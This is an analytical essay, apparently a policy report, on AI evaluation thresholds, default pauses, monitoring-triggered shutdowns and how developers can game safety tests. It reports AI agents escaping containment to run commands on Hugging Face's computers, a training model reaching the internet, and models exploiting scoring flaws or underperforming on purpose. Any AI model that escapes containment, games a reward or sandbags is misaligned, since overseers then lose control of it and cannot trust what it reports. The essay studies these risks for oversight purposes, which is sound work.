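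Outside reviewers have less power but have been willing to disagree. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. By then Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

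Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For METR's November review, it could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. Such reviews make it harder to hide a weak argument, but a reviewer who finds one cannot stop the release.

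Liability could influence even executives who do not care about safety, because a court might make their company pay damages. A worrying test result in the company's files could help show that it knew of the danger. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. But courts usually award damages after the harm, and the victims must connect that harm to the model. A catastrophe could also cost far more than the company could pay, so the threat of damages would not reflect the full harm. Liability is therefore a better deterrent for moderate harms than for the disasters these evaluations are meant to prevent, and it may discourage companies from looking for results that could be used against them.

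Koessler and colleagues suggest a stronger check. When a model crosses a threshold, the company might have to notify a regulator, who could veto the release or be required to approve it first. This would keep room for judgment but give the decision to someone who does not profit from the launch. Governments did something similar when they made central banks independent. It would also require the government action that Anthropic gave up waiting for when it dropped its pause rule.

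## The case for an automatic pause with human review

When a company or a regulator treats evaluation results as advice, work on the model usually continues while they deliberate. Supporters of a default pause want the riskiest work to stop as soon as a result meets an agreed condition, without anyone having to argue for stopping it. People would then decide whether to resume, and whether to do anything permanent, such as deleting the weights.

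Supporters of this position accept that test results can be ambiguous, so they leave the final judgment to people. They also accept that people with a launch date tend to judge in favour of launching, so they want work to stop automatically before the review begins. A mistaken pause wastes time and money, but reviewers can lift it, whereas they can't reverse a mistaken deletion and may not be able to reverse the effects of a mistaken decision to continue.

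### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and describes it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

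The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing it monitors, so the overhead for the company as a whole is unknown.

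People still carry out the pause. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so a dangerous run could last about an hour even if everyone did their job. The company told two members of Congress in September that it was building software to shut down AI systems automatically, according to The Next Web (2026).

Later that month an automatic shutdown failed after a model in training found a way onto the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That is five times as long as the August rule gives staff to clear an alert. OpenAI then suspended training for 11 days and restarted it on 1 October without internet access, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported. A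 company that relies on a default pause therefore has to rehearse it and have someone ready to end a run by hand.

### From live alerts to evaluation results

The 30-minute rule responds to what a model appears to be doing, so after an alert reviewers can read the logs and see whether the model really did enter a forbidden system. An evaluation result is much harder to clear because it concerns what a model could do. The doubt can last for weeks, as it did with Astra, and testers may never be able to rule the ability out. If a company copied the 30-minute rule word for word for evaluation results, almost every pause would become indefinite. Reviewers also need to be able to end a pause by showing that the safeguards are good enough even if the model is as capable as the result suggests.

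Evaluation results would also trigger far fewer pauses than monitoring alerts would. OpenAI ran an earlier monitoring system on its internal coding agents for five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, according to IT Brief UK. Many of these six or seven alerts a day came from staff deliberately testing the system. A developer might cross a capability threshold only a few times a year, so reviewers could spend weeks on each case. But each pause would hold up a whole model, and the pressure to end it would be much greater.

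The closest real example is OpenAI's partial pause of internal work with Astra in August. While OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability, it paused the activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the others continue. An inconclusive evaluation was enough to stop some work, although people chose what to stop after seeing the result.

### Who declares the trigger?

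No existing rule covers the whole process. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. A full design therefore has to combine elements from different sources.

Perez criticises "self-judging" triggers, which leave a company to decide whether it has crossed its own line. Under a default pause, the team that ran the test, or potentially an outside evaluator, could trigger the pause without permission from anyone responsible for the launch. They would only need to report that they could not rule out the dangerous ability. Work would stop, and a body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would then judge whether the model had crossed the threshold.

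People who have permission to stop something may still not do it. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026, in which riders walked past a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes, even though a marked emergency button was beside them. A default pause avoids this problem because nobody has to be the first to act.

### What stops, and what keeps running

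A large AI system has no single off switch because it runs on many computers, as Axios explained in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller et al., 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the possible interventions into levels, from hardware and buildings to the software and network connections through which a model acts. Each level has narrow and broad options. An operator can block one internet address or many, and can disconnect one chip or an entire data center.

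Ji and colleagues want officials to look for the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will halt the incident, because broader ones disrupt more harmless activity. Officials also need to know who controls that intervention, which may not be the developer, and how to check that it worked. Blocking access may be enough if a criminal is misusing a commercial model. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, officials may have to coordinate several broader measures.

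The guide covers incidents already under way, but the same questions apply to a test result. Suppose a model in training does alarmingly well on a hacking test. The developer could stop further training, wider internal use and preparations for release, while testers kept working with an isolated copy. If the testers had to stop too, nobody could find out whether the alarm was justified. For a model already on sale, the developer might suspend only its answers on the dangerous subject. Anthropic built something similar into Claude Fable 5, which passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

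A narrow stop is available only if someone built it beforehand. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### How long the pause lasts

Perez proposes that each emergency order from a government agency state its reasons, the conditions for resuming, and who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it based on new evidence. This would protect companies from officials who order a stop and then do nothing.

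If a company's own pause expired in the same way, its staff could just wait for it to end. It would be better to give the reviewers a deadline, perhaps a week for a first decision and a month for a full one, and to keep work stopped if they were late. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a related point about the company's slowdown in August. According to The Next Web, she argued that a lab should get enough time to meet a safety bar, which a fixed delay does not ensure.

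Someone also needs the power to lift a pause early, for instance if the test software was faulty or hospitals were relying on the model to defend their networks. The chief executive could have this power but would have to sign a record before work resumed. The record would include the test result, the reasons for the override and any objections from the reviewers, and it would go to the board and an outside evaluator. The pause should stay in place during an appeal, as it would under a bill in Congress that gives officials five days to answer a company's petition.

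### A higher bar for resuming

Evaluation scores fluctuate, so using the same threshold to pause and resume work could cause needless stops and starts. Thermostats can avoid a similar problem by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, rather than doing both at 20. Suppose a developer pauses work when a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks and resumes when it solves fewer. The same model might score 52 percent one week and 48 percent the next, so work would stop and start although nothing had changed. Staff could also repeat the test until they got the score they wanted. If the model had a 30 percent chance of falling below the threshold on each attempt, it would have an 83 percent chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

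Setting a lower score threshold for resuming than for pausing would reduce repeated switching between the two, but a model does not lose an ability while it is paused. Pausing and resuming therefore need different kinds of evidence. Reasonable doubt should be enough to pause. To resume, the developer should have to explain why the result was wrong, for instance by showing that the model had memorised the answers and then testing it on new tasks. Otherwise, the developer should have to show that its safeguards would hold if the result was right.

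OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows the risk of restarting work after fixing only the visible fault. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents overloaded an internal server that supplied software packages. Security staff removed exposed credentials, blocked a known line of attack and rebuilt the server, and the company restarted its hacking evaluations. Another team had noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people leading the response did not grasp what this meant. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

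The criteria for resuming can also be too vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's pause policy a score of 25 percent. The developer had promised that, in the worst case, it would delay or pause development until it had mitigated or contained a dangerous capability, but it did not explain what mitigation or containment would be sufficient.

The condition for restoring Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was clearer. The government had objected to one method of bypassing the safeguards, so Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method and the government checked the result. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Restarting in stages limits the damage if the reviewers are wrong. In August, OpenAI likewise kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also prioritized safety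 research when moving paused work into more secure environments.

### Will reviewers ever say no?

Reviewers inside a company see the disruption from a delay every day, while the danger may remain hypothetical. If they approve every restart, the pause becomes a brief formality. The company could publish how often they refuse or impose conditions, but a low rate would be hard to interpret because teams that expect a demanding review may prepare well for it.

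An independent certifier would be a stronger check. Perez reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Companies could also let these evaluators withhold approval for a restart, though a company that granted this power voluntarily could take it away. Without such independence, a default pause mainly provides some extra time and a signed decision that others can examine later.

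### A pause that everyone expects to end

If product teams expect reviewers to lift every pause after two weeks, they can add two weeks to the schedule and leave the safeguards unfinished. This is the same time-inconsistency problem as in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. If the restart depends on working safeguards, a team that has them ready may get through the review in days. This incentive works only if the company is prepared to stay paused when the safeguards aren't ready. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's slowdown looked genuine but said its length and strength would depend partly on market pressure.

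Even a sincere pause may be too short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the hazard after a pause of length v as w·e^(−mv), where w is the hazard at the start and m is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The pause has to begin while the hazard is still below an acceptable ceiling, last long enough to keep the work that follows below it too, and end before the developer's lead runs out. For instance, if the next models would carry eight times the acceptable hazard and research halves the hazard every year, the pause has to last three years.

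In one of the paper's worked examples, a pause would have to last 35.5 months even if it began immediately, but the developer's lead allows only 12. The figures depend on how fast safety research is assumed to progress, and nobody knows that rate well. If the gap is anywhere near this large, reviewers could use a pause to study the model and warn others, but the developer would still have to choose between losing its lead and resuming while the risk is above its own limit.

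## How often evaluations are wrong, and what each error costs

Responding automatically to evaluation results would do little harm if the tests were almost always right, but nobody should stop anything because of tests that are no better than guessing. A test can raise a false alarm about a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. To count these errors, researchers would need some models known to be dangerous and others known to be safe, which nobody has in biology. The evidence on accuracy is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from cases where two ways of measuring similar abilities gave different answers.

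### The zone of ambiguity

Developers could once argue that a model was safe because it knew less biology than experts did, but by early 2025 this argument was failing. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, even though the experts answered questions from their own specialties. In a February 2026 post for METR, the researcher Luca Righetti wrote that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so benchmarks alone can no longer rule out the risk.

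Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity", because passing the quick tests does not show that the risk is high either. A model that answers questions about a procedure may still be of little use to someone trying to carry it out.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people who were using models, which is somewhat closer to real misuse. Of the 57 novices recruited, ten had no science background and answered questions both with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and most of them did a single coding task, either with or without AI. Participants without AI could search the internet, and the longest tasks allowed 13 hours.

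Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. All the work took place on a computer, so the study could not show whether the novices would have succeeded in a laboratory.

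### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work. The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

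The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

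The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant, but the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

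After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also decided to pool the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the success rate. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the low rates that occurred, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36 percent of the time and a tripling 73 percent of the time. A company relying on the trial for warning would therefore miss a doubling in nearly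 two cases out of three.

The result still surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat, according to Righetti, a senior author on the trial. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

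The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The results would have triggered a developer's rule if it was tied to the computer tasks, but not if it was tied to the laboratory trial.

### What the trial can show about current models

The trial measured models that were already old when the results appeared in February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the seventh week and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

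Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a more specific reason for caution. With colleagues at RAND and at SecureBio, which builds biology tests for AI developers, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and chats with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before any laboratory work, a participant had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, a problem a model could solve from the sequences alone.

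According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. This made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had any chance of succeeding at the bench, and 12 of them (41 percent) did.

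The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written prompts better. A trial with current models could therefore show a larger effect, though nobody can say how large without running it.

Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. They completed separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project, so even a clear benefit from AI in this setting would not prove that a novice could make a weapon.

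### Scores that are too low or too high

A test score depends on the person writing the prompts and the software around the model, as well as on the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. A determined attacker with months to practise might get more from the same model. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so practice may help less than expected.

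A capable model can also fail because it was tested with the wrong software. An AI agent needs software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation tries to avoid this problem. Its staff first run a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software that suits it, and fix failures that have nothing to do with its ability. They also check that the limit on how much text the model could use was high enough. Even a careful tester can't include tools that outsiders may spend months building after a release. A model might also underperform deliberately.

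Leaked questions, by contrast, inflate scores. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early and asked people not to look up answers to the other. A model trained on the same web pages could have learned the answers before the test began. That concern led OpenAI to rebuild its hacking test for Astra.

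Models can also score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs, then re-scores them. A subtler problem is that METR's tasks have clearer instructions than real work does, and a program checks the answers. AI agents did substantially worse when METR had people judge the work as a whole.

A developer that knows a test always understates ability can compensate by lowering the threshold, but this doesn't work when the direction of the error is unknown. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Seth Donoughe, the former head of SecureBio's AI group, expects even controlled studies of people working with AI to overestimate performance in some respects and "badly underestimate it in others".

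### Tests that models have outgrown

Errors also grow when a test has too few tasks that are hard for the model. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February METR, where Cotra works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of those at least some of the time, which left too few hard tasks to show the limit of its ability.

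Suppose a developer had promised to pause at a time horizon of 24 hours. An estimate of 12 hours would not have triggered the pause, even though the true horizon could have been nearly three times the threshold. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near the top of the range, small choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting one modelling mistake cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older models. The human times are uncertain too, because some tasks had few successful human attempts and some had none. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the normal variation between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either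 direction.

The trend was much more stable, with the doubling time for horizons changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This is useful for planning but less so for a trigger, which depends on where a model stands today. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, an error by a factor of 2.3 in a horizon estimate would shift the date a model crosses a threshold by a little over four months.

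METR had by then built longer and harder tasks, on which public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but in March she decided this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so it isn't clear which of her forecasts was better.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November work also included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these still separate models from experts, but people have to grade them, and graders can disagree. Companies will therefore have the most trouble writing thresholds that anyone can check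 when the abilities involved are ones that models have not yet mastered.

Evidence from inside a company can be ambiguous too. METR staff examined confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders are even less able to judge.

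Biology tests rely on experts to write the questions and check the answers. Donoughe expects this to stop working once models know more than the experts. Testers could instead ask a model to predict the outcome of a new experiment, then run the experiment to check the prediction. He thinks this is promising, but it would not work for new theories or research directions, whose value may take years to become clear.

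Better evidence also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which developers launched four new frontier models. In his post for METR, Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are still informative, while developers keep using quick tests for each release. He limits this proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse. The developer would accept a higher risk for a few months and could tighten the safeguards if a trial then revealed a danger. A developer that has published its model's weights does not have this option.

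### How much doubt justifies a stop?

Since every test is sometimes wrong, a developer has to decide how likely danger must be before stopping a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given everything known after the test. Let *C* be the loss from stopping a safe model. Let *L* be the loss that stopping a dangerous model prevents, minus any loss the stop itself causes.

If the developer stops, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the stop was needless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it carries on, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Stopping is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as saying:

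*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the threshold that the probability *p* must exceed. Only *p* depends on the test result, so a developer can calculate the threshold before testing. People who give extra weight to irreversible harm can raise *L*, which lowers the threshold.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 percent of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones.

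| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32 percent, are dangerous. The other 95 are false alarms, even though the test correctly classifies 90 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of safe ones. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones 19 to 1, so the 10 percent of safe models that the test wrongly flags outnumber the dangerous models it catches.

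Acting on such a test can still make sense. Suppose *L* is 20 times *C*. The bar is then 1/21, or about 5 percent, and the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is far above it. If the developer never paused, the 50 dangerous models would lead to a total loss of 1,000 times *C*. If it paused every model, the 950 needless pauses would lead to a loss of 950 times *C*. If it paused only the flagged models, there would be 95 needless pauses and five misses, for a total loss of 195 times *C*.

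In this example, an untested model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, slightly above the bar of 4.8 percent. The developer should therefore hold back every model until it has been tested. The test is valuable mainly because it clears 860 models, of which only five, or 0.6 percent, are dangerous.

Pausing the flagged models is still right even if the numbers are fairly inaccurate. With this test, pausing is right if *L* is at least a little more than twice *C*. If *L* is 20 times *C*, pausing is right as long as at least one model in 180 is dangerous.

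Suppose that needlessly deleting a model does 100 times as much harm as needlessly pausing it, and that deletion averts the same loss. The bar rises to 100/120, or 83 percent, so a result that leaves a 32 percent chance of danger does not justify deletion. If a second, independent test of the same quality also flagged the model, the probability would rise to 81 percent, still slightly too low. A third such result would clear the bar. But this calculation compares deletion only with carrying on. If a pause averts the same loss with a hundredth of the harm, the developer should never delete the model, however strong the evidence. To be justified, deletion has to prevent something that a pause does not, such as theft of the weights.

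The same arithmetic shows why results in the zone of ambiguity are hard to act on. Suppose models have become so good at biology questions that the test flags every dangerous model and 90 percent of the safe ones. A flagged model then has a 5.5 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 5 percent before the test. The developer learns almost nothing from the result, so its decision depends on what it believed beforehand. A developer that started at 5 percent would pause, while one that started at 3 percent would end at 3.3 percent and carry on after seeing the same result.

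Developers run many tests, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each of which flags 10 percent of safe models, and pauses a model if any test flags it. A safe model's chance of passing all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the developer would pause about 65 percent of its safe models. If 5 percent of all models were dangerous and the tests together caught every one, only about 7.5 percent of flagged models would be dangerous.

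To bring the overall rate of false alarms back to 10 percent, each of the ten tests could flag only about 1 percent of safe models, which would normally mean missing more dangerous ones. Requiring several tests to agree, as some reactor safety systems do with their sensors, would also reduce false alarms but normally miss more dangerous models. Real tests are not fully independent, however. Righetti notes that scores on many benchmarks seem to rise together, so the overall false alarm rate for ten such tests would probably be below the 65 percent expected from independent tests.

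### What goes into the costs

A company can estimate some of *C* from its own accounts, such as lost sales, idle computers and staff time spent reviewing the result. The benefits that users lose are harder to value. If a pause delays a research tool by three months, some scientific results will come later, but nobody knows which ones or what they would have been worth. Adding safeguards also deprives users of some benefits, because filters sometimes refuse harmless scientific questions. Righetti thinks developers can reduce these refusals by introducing filters early and improving them as customers complain.

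A pause can also delay defensive use. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help the software's owners fix them, and each month of delay leaves those flaws open. The delay does little harm if attackers have nothing comparable, but it could do a great deal if a criminal group already has a similar model. The developer usually doesn't know which is true, so it can't estimate this part of *C* with any confidence.

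False alarms also make later alarms less useful. If staff see reviewers lift two pauses out of three because the model was safe, they may prepare less carefully for the next pause or press for an early restart. A company could track this afterwards by counting overrides and late responses, but it can't reliably estimate the loss of trust in advance. The loss would also depend on how managers explained the false alarms, because employees who expect two alarms in three to be false have less reason to be annoyed by them.

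*L* is the most uncertain quantity. It depends on how much damage an attack would do, how likely someone is to use this model to carry one out, and whether they could have done so with another model. The damage is the easiest part to imagine. The probabilities are much harder to estimate because there are few past cases to count. The share of models that are dangerous is just as hard to estimate.

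Suppose an attack would cause $200 billion of damage and a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of leading to one. *L* is then about $2 billion. If a needless one-month pause costs $100 million, *L* is 20 times *C*, as in the example above. But the chance of an attack could just as easily be 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

| Chance that a dangerous model leads to an attack | *L* as a multiple of the cost of a pause | Bar for a pause | Bar for deletion |
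|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2 | 33 percent | 98 percent |
| 1 percent | 20 | 5 percent | 83 percent |
| 10 percent | 200 | 0.5 percent | 33 percent |

A 32 percent chance that a flagged model is dangerous is easily enough to justify a pause in two of these cases and falls just short in the third. It is not enough to justify deletion in any of them, although it comes close when the chance of an attack is 10 percent. Two people whose estimates of the chance of an attack differ by a factor of 100 could therefore agree on most of what to do with this result. Agreement would be much harder if the test had left the probability that the model is dangerous at 5 percent.

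If each month of the pause costs $100 million and *L* stays at $2 billion, a 32 percent chance of danger justifies a pause of about nine months. After that, the developer would need new evidence of danger to continue. *L* is only this large if someone uses the pause to add safeguards or find out whether the alarm was right. If the developer waits and then releases the same model, it only delays most of the expected damage.

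## How triggers can be gamed

The worked examples so far assume that a test stays equally accurate after a developer commits to pausing based on its result. In practice it would probably become less accurate, because people who stand to lose from a measurement have a reason to influence it. This is known as Goodhart's law. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with school exams, where scores measure ability well but become less useful the more people "teach to the test".

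A developer facing a pause wants low scores, which are much easier to get than the high scores schools want. Testers who write poor prompts, give the model few tools or stop early will make it look weaker than it is, even if nobody means to cheat.

Suppose gaming lets 25 more dangerous models through in the example of 1,000 models, so the test catches 20 of the 50 dangerous ones instead of 45. It then clears 885 models, of which 30 (3.4 percent) are dangerous, up from 0.6 percent. If a miss is still 20 times as bad as a needless pause, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 195 needless pauses to 695. If the test missed 43 of the 50, the developer would do better to ignore it and pause every model.

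*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI agents, distinguishes between gaming a fixed evaluation system and weakening the system itself. Better tests help when the system is fixed but may help much less when the party being tested can also weaken the tests, though the paper only conjectures this second point. AI developers can already weaken the tests, since they usually choose them, run them and set the thresholds.

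### Easier tests and missing tests

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the safety reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with three models in spring 2025. OpenAI gave its o3 model a virology test in which each question had one correct option. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59 percent, so o3 appeared to be no improvement. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent.

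A rule that depended on whether o3 was better at virology than o1 would have produced opposite results for the two versions. But SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, and OpenAI clearly explained a change it had made to another test, so the discrepancy is poor evidence of bad faith.

Developers can also leave out a comparison that would make a score look worrying. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

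A developer can also get a low score by testing a model only with its safeguards switched on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for safety reports, warns that the model may then look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. OpenAI avoids this problem by testing a version that almost never refuses.

Sometimes the dispute is over whether a model needs new tests. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a case that her group, the Midas Project, investigated. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", but a spokesperson told the group that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. Google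 later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

### Scores just below the line

In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49 percent of the time. MASK measures a model's inclination to lie, not its ability, but a developer could game a capability threshold in the same way.

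A score of 49 percent against a limit of 50 looks suspicious but doesn't prove that xAI aimed for it. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance would typically move a score in this range by about 1.6 percentage points. Outsiders would need many results to see whether scores cluster just below the limit. The 71.9 percent figure is much clearer evidence, and Gallagher could identify the problem only because xAI had committed to a number.

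Thresholds stated in words leave more room for argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from an industry body, points out that developers' biology thresholds all refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help.

OpenAI had a dispute of this kind in February 2026, when it classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal use of such a model. Gallagher reports that the company acknowledged it might not appear to have met this requirement. It called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI had no robust way to measure.

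The list of required safeguards contains no such condition, but the description of the risk beside it mentions long-range autonomy, which gives OpenAI's interpretation some support. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous, but nobody outside the company could settle the question before the release.

### Would older rules have stopped today's models?

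Small changes to thresholds can add up without anyone noticing. To prevent this, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, proposes that developers act as if they had written their rules several years ago. It imagines a rule from 2020 that would pause development if an AI seemed deceptive, pretended to share its developers' aims, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done all of these things or come close, so the essay argues that companies should stop now until safety researchers agree on the right protections and the companies have put them in place. People can dispute whether models have really passed each milestone, but the essay says developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

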